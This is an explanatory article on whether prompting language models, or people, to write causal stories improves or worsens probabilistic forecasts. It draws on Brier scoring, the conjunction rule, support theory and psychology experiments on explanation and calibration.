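# When asking a model to tell a causal story helps or hurts its predictions

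## What it means to ask for a causal story, and how predictions are scored

A causal story is an account of how a chain of causes and effects leads to one outcome. People commonly tell such stories when they make predictions. A doctor describes how an infection will progress, or an analyst explains how a dispute between two governments will end in sanctions. Managers, courts and regulators often demand the story along with the prediction. Companies and researchers now ask the same of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Writing out the story may help a model use relevant knowledge, but it may also make the story's outcome seem more likely than it is.

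### Five requests that look alike

On September 17, 2024 Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities for future events, opened a question about a food recall. On June 30 the Minnesota company Michael Foods had recalled about 4,620 pounds of liquid egg because the label did not mention milk, an allergen. Would the US Department of Agriculture list the recall as closed before October 1? A researcher could put this to a person or a language model in at least five ways:

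1. Give the probability as a single number and write nothing else.
2. Set out your reasons, then give the probability.
3. Give the probability, then your reasons in a sentence or two.
4. Write a film scene, set after the deadline, in which two experts look back on the recall and mention the probability they had given it.
5. Say how often similar recalls close in time, list the separate ways in which this one could close or stay open, adjust, and give the probability.

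Requests for more than a bare number differ considerably, though it is easy to group them all under "explanation". A rationale, the written reasons that accompany a prediction, need not be a story; it can be a list of considerations that point in different directions.

The bare prompt in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) ends by telling the model to reply with exactly one decimal number between 0 and 1. A model that gives only a number can still use a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in similar cases. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a clinical prompt that tells the model to consider how common a condition is in the general population, update on the evidence about the patient, and then print two probabilities with no other text. Using a base rate is therefore separate from writing a rationale, and an experiment that adds both at once cannot show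 which one changed the predictions.

The order of reasons and number matters because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so its written reasons can affect the number only if they come first. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called its chain of thought. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a prompt that requires the model to reason first and explains how its confidence will be scored. In *OptimismBench* (2026), the model must instead give an estimate from 0 to 100, then one or two sentences on the key factors. However, many recent models reason out of the reader's sight before they reply, so a model may work through its reasons before choosing a number even when its reply gives the number first.

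The film scene comes from *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), which tested 12 models on Metaculus questions. Lu used a narrative prompt, an instruction to write a fictional scene that contains the prediction. The script had to be under 150 words and show the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock talking, the day after the deadline, about what did or did not happen. Under the prompt's rules, the experts' models were never wrong, and the number had to be above 50% if the event had occurred and below 50% if it had not, so the scene committed the model to one outcome. The models scored worse with this prompt than with a direct prompt, an instruction to predict without a fictional frame.

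A structured rationale splits the forecast into parts that a reader can check one at a time. In the version that Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built for models that search the web, the model first derives a base probability, from a quantitative model where one suits the question. It then looks for factors that the base probability leaves out and gives each a multiplier, above 1 if the factor favours "yes" and below 1 if it favours "no". The multipliers apply to the odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

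final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

Suppose 85% of similar recalls close in time. The base odds are 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.67. If a staff shortage at the department has a multiplier of 0.7, the odds fall to 3.97, or a probability of 80%. Multiplying is valid only if the factors are independent given the outcome, so the model has to merge or drop any that share a cause.

Other structured rationales describe several paths to each outcome. This is similar to scenario forecasting, where each scenario may have a low probability, as OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* explains. A single causal story describes only one path, so the reader has to guess how many others there were.

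### The inside view and the outside view

Lu published two models' answers to the recall question. The direct prompt had told both models to start from base rates and then adjust. OpenAI's o3 wrote that 85% of comparable recalls close within three months. It subtracted 7 points for administrative delay and 3 for uncertainty about its own estimate, then added 5 because this recall was small and simple, for a forecast of 80%. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, wrote that outbreaks linked to poultry and eggs had made regulators cautious, that they would therefore be slow to close recalls, and that this one might well stay open past the deadline. It put the chance of closing in time at 30%, and the recall did close in time.

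GPT-4o-mini had mostly taken the inside view, predicting from the details of the case. o3 had begun with the outside view, predicting from the record of similar cases. The distinction goes back to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), who called the two approaches "internal" and "external" in *Intuitive Prediction*. They thought the neglect of base rates was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction, and said it led to the "planning fallacy", the habit of underestimating how long a project will take even after years of missed deadlines. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a later article on risk taking, attributes overly optimistic forecasts to an inside view that anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

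The best-known example is Kahneman's own. Each member of a team writing a school textbook on decision making privately guessed that a draft would take about two more years. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that some 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in that case a fluke that should not count as evidence. He bases his argument instead on the general point that a well-chosen class of cases shows roughly where the answer lies.

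Choosing the reference class well is the hard part. Kahneman and Tversky asked whether a forecast of a new book's sales should draw on books by the same author, on the same topic, or of the same general type. For the recall, the class also had to reflect how long the recall had already been open. By o3's figures, which came without a source, 75 in every 100 such recalls close within about 80 days, and another 10 close between then and the end of the third month. This one had run for 79 days by September 17, so if it was still open, it belonged to the slowest quarter. Of the 25 recalls in that quarter, 10 close by the end of the third month, or 40%. Details of the case might justify a higher number, but 85% was the wrong place to start. GPT-4o-mini's losing forecast was the closer of the two to 40%.

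### The narrative fallacy and the opposite intuition

Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the problem with stories its popular name, the "narrative fallacy", in *The Black Swan* (2007). In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *narrative fallacy* entry, he describes how hard people find it to consider a series of facts "without weaving an explanation into them". Taleb grants that explanations bind facts together and make them easier to remember, but he sees harm when an explanation "increases our impression of understanding". People first fit a coherent story to facts that do not warrant it, and then trust the story. A forecaster who takes only the first step may come to no harm. There is good evidence that people trust detail too much. In *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that both lay people and experts broke the conjunction rule, under which a detailed scenario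 can never be more likely than a broader one that contains it.

Against this stands an intuition at least as old, that whoever understands the causes predicts better. The statistician Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces its modern form to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, philosophers who in 1948 equated explanation with prediction, and finds that whole disciplines still assume a model that explains well will predict well. Shmueli's objection is mathematical. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three terms:

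expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is error that no model can remove. Bias comes from having the wrong model, and variance comes from estimating the model from limited data. Someone who wants to explain tries to eliminate bias, whereas someone who wants to predict cares only about the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. If the noise is 1, a true but complex model with no bias and a variance of 3 has an expected error of 4, while a simpler, false model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 0.5 has an expected error of 2.5. Shmueli was writing about statistical models, and nobody can compute the variance of a paragraph of prose, but each detail a forecaster adds to a story is still one more thing to get wrong.

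The intuition has defenders. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) accepts that there are sound general arguments why better explanations should usually predict better, while noting how little work has examined the link. It also recalls the discovery of Pluto: Uranus and Neptune strayed from their predicted paths, which pointed to a fault in the astronomers' model. (Pluto later turned out to be far too light to have pulled them off course, so the story led to a real planet for a wrong reason.)

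Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2022) make the bolder claim in *Conviction Narrative Theory* that people use narratives to make choices under radical uncertainty, where nobody can list the outcomes or assign probabilities to them. People adopt a story that explains the facts, use it to imagine what each choice would bring, and act on how those futures feel. A government that likens a new virus to flu will expect a different future from one that likens it to plague. This may well be how people decide, and there may be no better way when the odds are unknowable, but it doesn't follow that adding a story makes a probability more accurate. The recall question is also hardly a case of radical uncertainty, since it has two outcomes, a deadline and past recalls to count.

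### The Brier score and calibration

One recall cannot settle the dispute, since a 30% forecast ought to precede a "yes" three times in ten. Researchers need many questions and a rule for scoring them. Most use a rule from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written for the US Weather Bureau. For each yes-or-no question, take the stated probability *f*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the difference. The Brier score is the average over all *N* questions:

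Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large.

Take ten questions of which seven come true, and four forecasters who answer all ten.

| Forecasts | Sum of squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.10 | 0.21 |
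| 90% on every question | 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% on every question | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 80% on the seven that come true, 50% on the other three | 7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.03 | 0.10 |

Suppose the forecaster who said 70% writes a persuasive story for each question and moves to 90%, while 70% of the events still occur. Accuracy falls to the level of someone who answers 50% to everything, because the forecaster has lost calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a forecaster gives the same probability *p* every time and a share *q* of the events occur, the score equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Here the first term is 0.21 whatever the forecaster says, and the second rises from 0 to 0.04. The second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggeration makes the score worse. Brier remarked that a forecaster "is fooling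 nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

The last row of the table shows how a story could help. That forecaster knew something that set the seven questions apart from the three, and the score fell by half. Lu's direct prompt uses "resolution" to mean giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that do not. A causal story might improve resolution by bringing out such knowledge, but it might also damage calibration by inflating every probability, and the score reflects the net result.

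Small samples can mislead. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, seven or fewer will happen about 7% of the time by chance. Lu used 464 questions. The difficulty of the questions also matters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a low score alone does not show how much a model has drawn from each question, and compares models with a forecast of the base rate. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster can score 0.0475 by answering 5% every time, without understanding anything about the individual events.

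### Accuracy, confidence and the reader's trust

Asking a model for a causal story can change a prediction's accuracy, its confidence, and how much readers trust it. The table separates accuracy from confidence but leaves out trust, because a story can persuade readers to act as though a 70% forecast were certain without changing the forecast or its Brier score. To measure trust, researchers have to ask readers how much they would rely on the forecast, or watch what they do with it. Readers might well trust o3's answer on the recall, with its percentiles and its median of 55 days, more than a bare 80%, and they could easily miss the misapplied base rate.

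### From people to language models

Much of the evidence on these effects comes from experiments on people, but some of it probably carries over to language models. Models learn from text that people wrote, much of which explains why things happened, and the advice in Lu's direct prompt comes from a book for human forecasters. Cao and colleagues describe how models that search for evidence often weigh it in prose and then attach a probability, with no calculation connecting the two. With the direct prompt, Lu's models were typically overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. Taleb expected the same of machines, reasoning that anything that stores information benefits from compressing it and that a story is a form of compression.

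The analogy can also fail. A person who has told a story remembers it and may feel they have to defend it, but a model can answer the same question many times with no memory of its earlier attempts. Lu averaged five of these answers for each forecast. People may also decide first and find reasons afterwards, whereas a model's written reasoning is used directly to compute the words that follow. The direction of the error may differ too. Under Lu's fictional prompt, two of Anthropic's Claude models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. They were underconfident, whereas the narrative fallacy would lead one to expect overconfidence.

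## What probability theory says about stories and forecasts

Probability theory shows how a story told by a person or a model can make a forecast too high or too low. Only experiments can show how often each error occurs, because that depends on how people and models use stories.

### The conjunction rule

The case against stories starts with the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

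Whenever A and B both happen, A happens, so adding B to a prediction of A can never make it more likely. Tversky and Kahneman point out that this holds whether or not A and B are independent.

In a five-step story about the egg recall, Michael Foods traces the mislabelled cartons and sends its paperwork to the department. An official checks the paperwork and finds nothing new, and the department updates its list before October 1. If each step has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier steps have happened, the probability of the story so far is 0.80 after one step, then 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and finally 0.33.

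Yet each added step makes the story sound more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the errors they found to people finding it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. The first probability is higher, and it pulls up their estimate of the second. Someone who judged the recall story by its last step would give it a probability of 0.8.

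Some details should raise a forecaster's confidence. If the forecaster learns that the company has already sent its paperwork, the first two steps are certain, and the probability of the story conditional on that fact rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. A guessed detail is one more thing that has to come true, but in a well-written paragraph it can be hard to tell from a known fact.

The rule also limits only the probability of the story. The department might close the recall in time by some other route, for example after the check turns up a small problem that the company quickly fixes. The probability of closing in time is therefore at least 0.33, and it could well be 0.8. A forecaster who multiplied the probabilities of the steps and reported 33% as the chance of closing in time would be making a mistake too.

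The product of the steps' probabilities is the right forecast only when every step is necessary, as in a plan that fails if any step fails. Failure then has a probability of 0.67, split among five stories in which the plan fails at the first step (0.20), second (0.16), third (0.13), fourth (0.10) or fifth (0.08). Each is less likely than the success story, at 0.33, so a planner who compares stories one at a time will pick success, although failure is twice as likely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios favour the successful execution of a plan over its failure, which can come about in many unlikely ways.

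### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such judgments in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula. Each description A has a support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

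P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A description generally gains support when someone unpacks it, that is, lists the separate ways the event could happen. "Homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" tends to have more support than "homicide", though both cover the same deaths. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) compares this to a coastline, whose measured length increases as the map becomes more detailed.

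A causal story describes one possibility closely and leaves the others lumped together as "anything else". Koehler and colleagues proposed that people discount this lump more heavily when the possibility in focus has more support. In their model, the support for "anything else" is the sum of the rivals' separate supports multiplied by a weight

w = 1 − b × s(A)

where b is a positive constant. Suppose the outcome in focus has a support of 4, three rivals have 2 each, and b is 0.1. Someone who gave the rivals their full weight would judge the outcome 40% likely. With w at 0.6, the judgment is 4 / (4 + 3.6), or 53%. Now let a good story raise the outcome's support to 6. At full weight the judgment would be 50%, but w has fallen to 0.4 and the judgment is 71%. The story has added support for its own outcome and also taken attention away from the rivals.

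To test the model, Koehler and colleagues told 115 Stanford students and staff that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and named one course the student had taken. They then asked for the probability of each major. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but 108 of the 115 people gave higher totals. Totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was unusual, such as French literature. Evidence that fitted all four majors had made each seem more likely, although evidence can't validly raise all four probabilities at once because their total must stay at 100%.

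Support theory predicts that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities will add up to 100%. Checking that a forecaster's "yes" and "no" add up therefore won't reveal that a story has inflated one of them in a yes-or-no forecast. The inflation shows up only when someone breaks the other answer into parts. Redelmeier and colleagues found this effect of unpacking in doctors, and *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* reports that lawyers also give higher probabilities to possibilities described in more detail.

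Unpacking does not always have the effect that support theory predicts. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski did not find it when they compared judgments of packed and unpacked descriptions of the same events and varied how typical the named example was. A long list of far-fetched ways to fail may do little to correct a forecast.

### The law of total probability

The case for stories uses the same mathematics. If a set of paths covers every case and no two of them can happen together, the probability of an event E is

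P(E) = Σ P(path) × P(E | path)

where the bar means "given" and the sum runs over all the paths. Suppose an investor wants the probability that share prices will fall by a tenth within a year, and thinks it depends on the central bank.

| Path | Probability of the path | Probability of the fall on that path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank raises interest rates | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| It leaves them alone | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
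| It cuts them | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.14 |

The forecast is 14%. An investor who tells only the first story can guess too high, at 20%, by treating the rate rise as certain, or too low, at 10%, by ignoring the other ways a fall could happen. Three short causal stories work better here than one long one. In the first, for example, higher rates make borrowing more expensive, which cuts profits. The stories help the investor see what the forecast depends on.

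The sum is correct only if the list includes every path and no paths overlap. If there is also a 10% chance of a banking crisis that the investor has not thought of, and a crisis brings the fall nine times in ten, the true figure is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 22%. If paths overlap, the forecaster counts some cases twice and the total is too high. The law guarantees that the forecast is consistent with the numbers in the table, but those numbers can still be wrong.

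A single story is good enough when one path has nearly all the weight. With a 95% chance of a rate rise, and the other 5% split between the remaining paths, the total probability comes to about 19%, close to the 20% that the first story gives by itself. Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that everyday life is mostly like this, because most things that happen to us have one or a few definable causes, which makes learning and planning much easier. A physicist could describe a broken vase as stress and spreading cracks among countless molecules, but the useful account is that the cat knocked it off the shelf. This is a good reason for people to think in causes, but it helps forecasters less. After the vase breaks, the cat may be the only plausible cause, but the day before, the cat and the shelf would have been weak grounds for predicting a breakage.

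Johnson and colleagues report that people often leave out the sum. In one study, participants learned that one government policy was likelier than another and then predicted market prices. In one version, the researchers gave the probabilities as 75% and 25%. Predictions changed a great deal when the researchers varied the effect of the likelier policy, but not at all when they varied the effect of the less likely one. Participants had rounded 75% up to 100% and 25% down to zero. Johnson and colleagues add that there are exceptions, for instance when the less likely possibility involves danger, and that expertise may help.

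### When nobody knows the probabilities

The same authors nevertheless defend stories, because they doubt that anyone can fill in a table like the investor's for most decisions that matter. They imagine the head of a toaster company who is thinking of making blenders. She considers three possibilities: the engineers fail (probability 0.4), the product works but does not sell (0.35), or the venture succeeds (0.25). It is hard to justify 0.4 over 0.2, because the company has never designed a blender and it is unclear which past failures she should count. She has also left out new competitors and regulators, and she cannot list everything else she has left out. Some quantities also change while people are trying to estimate them, such as the risk of dying from a virus that is still mutating.

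According to conviction narrative theory, a story is a reasonable tool in such cases, even though nobody can show that it is the best one. People get ready-made stories from others, and stories that led to bad decisions tend to die out. A person who acts on a story also learns from the result and can revise it. Tuckett and Nikolic (2017) presented an earlier version of the theory in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, where they stress that stories let people feel convinced enough to act. Johnson and colleagues accordingly judge stories by whether they are reasonable, not by the standard of rational calculation.

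Defenders of probability can reply that it may describe people's judgments well even if people calculate nothing, or that the mind approximates the calculation, for example by imagining a sample of cases. Johnson and colleagues answer that under radical uncertainty there are no probabilities to approximate. Other critics think their theory requires too much of stories, since a fragment of a story can bias a decision even when it contains too little to predict anything.

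Conviction is useful to someone who has to launch a product and stick with it, but a forecast has to be accurate. A question with a deadline can always be scored, even if people knew very little when they answered it. If people who tell stories get better Brier scores on such questions, the stories helped, and we don't need a theory of probability to conclude that. The authors concede that little is known about which features of stories lead to good decisions.

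### One reasoning text out of many

A language model that reasons before it answers also follows one path at a time. Let r stand for a reasoning text that the model might write. The probability that it ends with a given answer is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

where the sum runs over every text it could write. This is the law of total probability again, but the quantities have changed. In the investor's table, the weights were the chances that the world would take each path. Here they are the chances that the model will write each text, and the result is the probability that the model gives an answer, which may be far from the probability that the answer is right.

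Suppose a model is asked the recall question many times. In 60% of its answers it writes mostly about the company's good record and forecasts 90%. In another 30% it writes mostly about staff shortages and forecasts 40%, and in the last 10% it describes a possible dispute over the new label and forecasts 10%. Its average forecast is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 67%. A user who asks once gets one of the three forecasts instead of this average, and the story the model writes affects which one. After two sentences on staff shortages, for example, it will seldom forecast 90%.

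A model can avoid committing to one path. Many models write objections to their own first idea, and a single text can describe several paths, weigh them and add up their probabilities. A prompt can ask for this calculation, but one that asks for a single story, like the film scene in Lu's experiment, rules it out.

The user can also ask many times and average the forecasts. Suppose that events of this kind happen a share *q* of the time. Let *m* be the model's average forecast, *v* the variance of its forecasts from one attempt to the next, and *n* the number of attempts averaged. Then

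expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*m* − *q*)² + *v*/*n*

These are the noise, squared bias and variance of Shmueli's formula. In the example, *m* is 0.67 and *v* is about 0.086. If half of such recalls close in time, the expected score is 0.365 for a single attempt and 0.296 for the average of five attempts, the number Lu used. With unlimited attempts the score falls to 0.279, which is still worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

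Averaging removes the random variation between attempts but leaves the bias, *m* − *q*. The bias may come from paths that the model never writes about, like the investor's banking crisis, or from paths that it writes about more often than they happen. The forecasts may also be too extreme whatever text precedes them. In this example, taking the most common answer is worse than averaging. It gives 90% every time, for an expected score of 0.41, and it repeats the rounding up that Johnson and colleagues found in people.

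Asking for a bare number doesn't recover the 67% either. It is a different prompt, and the formula doesn't require the model's immediate answer to equal the average of its reasoned ones. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two is closer to the truth.

### The argument for "narrative bias"

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* that language models are prone to "narrative bias", the tendency to produce coherent causal explanations that the available evidence does not justify. For example, a model might summarise a company's call with investors as a simple story of growth and ignore the warning signs in it. They attribute the bias to training, arguing that learning to predict the next piece of text rewards fluent and consistent writing over a faithful account of uncertainty.

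Next-word training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its texts, including how often their writers express doubt, and penalizes it for exaggerating them. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose that 70% of the texts that begin "After the profit warning, the shares" go on with "fell" and 30% with "rose". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that exaggerates to 0.95 and 0.05 averages 0.93.

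Two better arguments lead to the same conclusion. The first is that the training texts may not match the world. Writers usually explain a price move after it has happened, and Kong and colleagues note, under another heading, that news coverage tends to pass over firms that fail or quietly leave the market. The second is that later training on people's preferences could cause the problem, if people prefer confident answers. Kong and colleagues treat this as a separate fault, which they call "objective bias". The distinction matters because a developer would correct the first problem by changing the texts and the second by changing what training rewards.

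The sum over reasoning texts suggests another route, which requires no flaw in training. If a model has matched its training texts perfectly and most of those texts are confident, its individual answers will usually be confident too. For example, seven times in ten it will write a confident account of why the shares fell, and three times in ten an equally confident account of why they rose. The model's uncertainty is real, but it appears only in the differences between attempts, so a reader who sees one attempt can't detect it.

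Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that none of the five biases they looked for was discussed in more than 28% of the papers. They also surveyed 112 researchers and practitioners. Of the 50 who answered every required question, 74% said that ready-made tools for checking bias were scarce or non-existent. These figures show that the field pays little attention to such biases, but they don't measure how often models tell unjustified stories or whether those stories make forecasts worse. The closest evidence is an earlier study, cited by Kong and colleagues, which found that models' summaries tended to make neutral or negative text more positive. That finding doesn't cover forecasts, and it doesn't show whether next-word training caused the distortion.

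The paper proposes measuring the bias directly by giving the system scrambled or irrelevant information and checking whether it still produces a detailed causal story or a confident trade. Finding the cause would also require comparing a model that has only had next-word training with the same model after training on people's preferences. If only the second produced confident stories from scrambled data, next-word training would not be the cause.

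## Laboratory experiments on people asked to explain or imagine an outcome

### Explaining an invented event

Psychologists have measured how much a story changes people's predictions by giving them an outcome to explain and then asking how likely it is. Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977) began this line of work with detailed case histories of psychiatric patients. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes how participants wrote down why a particular event, such as a suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have happened later in a patient's life. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, participants who had explained it thought it more likely than people who had not.

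Later experiments found the same shift in predictions about elections, sports and people's own performance. For instance, people who explained why they might do well on a future anagram task thought success was more likely. In one experiment that Hirt and Markman cite, people were still more confident a week later in a theory they had explained. Explaining an outcome can also change what people do, so when forecasters can influence the result, their explanation may help bring it about.

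Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely even when people aren't asked to explain it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match after the regular season, but the effect did not appear in predictions of the team's record.

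In both experiments, some students also explained the event they had imagined, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who had only imagined it. The causes in a causal story may therefore matter less than imagining the outcome. But each experiment had fewer than a hundred students, so Carroll could easily have missed a small extra effect of explaining.

Carroll attributed the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Derek Koehler offered a different account in a 1991 review. As Hirt and Markman summarise it, a person who explains an outcome temporarily assumes it is true and checks how well the evidence fits, but doesn't check whether the same evidence fits another outcome just as well. The two accounts suggest different remedies. Carroll's suggests that people need facts supporting another outcome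 to come to mind, while Koehler's suggests that anything that makes them drop the temporary assumption should work.

### Adding a cause to a prediction

The best-known experiment on professional forecasters comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 article on the conjunction rule. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

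The longer scenario can't be more likely than the shorter one, so at least one of these averages was wrong, though it isn't obvious which. No individual analyst broke the conjunction rule, because each saw only one version. Poland had been under martial law since the previous December, and the mention of an invasion may have reminded analysts of a real danger that the other group overlooked. In that case, 0.14% was too low, and the added detail helped analysts use relevant knowledge. Neither event happened in 1983, and the two forecasts' Brier scores barely differ, since both are below 0.0001.

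In other problems from the same article, individual respondents made the error themselves. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. Wording also affected how often people made the error. When asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second a higher figure. When asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. People seem to see that one group contains the other when they picture actual men, which suggests that a forecaster could avoid some of these errors by counting cases.

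### When knowing the cause helps

Causes can also help people use a base rate they would otherwise ignore. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 8 of them but also comes out positive for 50 of the 990 healthy women. The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 8/58, or about 14%. Many people answer close to 80%, the test's detection rate, because they neglect how rare the cancer is.

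Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007) gave the false positives a cause, a harmless cyst that can look like a tumour on the scan. This gives people two possible causes of a positive result, and so a reason to ask how common each one is. Shengelia and Lagnado (2021), in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, report that base-rate neglect fell when participants could map the numbers onto a causal structure. Their answers were more accurate but still not fully correct.

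The benefit has been hard to reproduce. McNair and Feeney (2015) found it only among people who were good with numbers, and the second of their two experiments showed no overall benefit. Shengelia and Lagnado also describe an experiment in which causal explanations of figures such as false-positive rates drew people's attention to the statistics but did not make their judgments more accurate. Causal explanations may help people see which numbers matter without helping them do the arithmetic.

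Shengelia and Lagnado saw something similar when they told 127 participants about a child who arrives at hospital bleeding from the mouth. Of children admitted with this symptom, 1 in 100 had been abused and 1 in 1,000 had a rare blood disorder. Participants then learned of bruises, an X-ray said to show fractures, a positive test for the disorder, and a second expert who saw no fractures. After each step they estimated the probability of abuse and of the disorder. Overall they revised their estimates in the right direction, but they misjudged how much each piece of evidence should count. Part of the error came from differences in their beliefs about what caused what.

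A satisfying explanation may also lack the information a forecaster needs most. In *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, Vasil and Lombrozo (2022) told people about odd pairs of facts, such as a link between coastal residents raising twins and detecting approaching tsunamis early. They varied how strongly the two facts were correlated and whether people learned of a mechanism connecting them. Across five experiments with 1,730 participants, people who rated an explanation gave more weight to the mechanism and less to the correlation than those who rated whether one thing caused the other.

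A forecast depends heavily on how strongly the cause is connected to the effect. In a standard example from philosophy that Vasil and Lombrozo mention, untreated syphilis is a good explanation of why someone developed paresis, a late complication that damages the brain, even if only a small percentage of people with syphilis ever develop it. A doctor who predicted paresis for every such patient would usually be wrong. But Vasil and Lombrozo also found that knowing the mechanism gave people a better basis for generalizing to distant cases. In nineteenth-century Vienna, for example, mothers died more often in a clinic staffed by doctors who also performed autopsies. Someone who knew only the death rates could not have predicted what would happen if the doctors washed their hands.

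Looking for a general reason can get in the way of learning. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, taught people to sort examples into categories, using artefacts in one experiment and descriptions of people in the other. When a simple pattern fitted most but not all of the examples, learners who explained why each example belonged to its category did worse than those who did not. Explaining made them look for a broad pattern, and they applied it to the exceptions too. Looking for a broad pattern is useful when the pattern has no exceptions, but patterns in the events people forecast usually have many.

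Zheng, Marsh, Nickerson and Kleinberg (2020), in *How Causal Information Affects Decisions*, gave some participants causal information relevant to a choice and withheld it from others. The information helped in unfamiliar, invented settings, but in familiar areas such as everyday health, people who received it chose worse than those who did not. Perhaps people who already have workable beliefs about a subject find it hard to combine them with somebody else's diagram. Krynski and Tenenbaum's cyst, by contrast, supplied missing information in a problem that was new to most participants. Whether a causal account helps seems to depend on what the person already knows, so applying results from invented settings to experts is risky.

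### Reasons against one's own answer

If people neglect whatever a story leaves out, an obvious remedy is to make them write down the missing information. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested this remedy with two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants first answered ten questions by choosing an answer and giving a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. Before answering ten more, they listed every reason they could find for and against each possible answer.

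For the 68 people in the analysis, average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and the share of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. The Brier score improved from 0.246, barely better than answering 50% every time, to 0.209. Nearly half of that gain came from better calibration. The rest came from more correct answers and better resolution, though neither change was statistically reliable by itself.

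A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. Participants chose an answer, wrote either one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each, and then gave the probability that it was right. The table shows the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the share of answers that were right, so lower is better.

| Reasons written | Calibration error under ordinary instructions | Calibration error after writing reasons |
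|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One against it | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, probably because people already think of such reasons unprompted. Koriat and colleagues concluded that only writing a contradicting reason helped, because only that group's improvement was statistically significant. But the group that wrote one reason of each kind improved by the same amount, 0.006, so its nonsignificant result is weak evidence that writing both failed. Stronger evidence comes from another group of 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing and showed no improvement.

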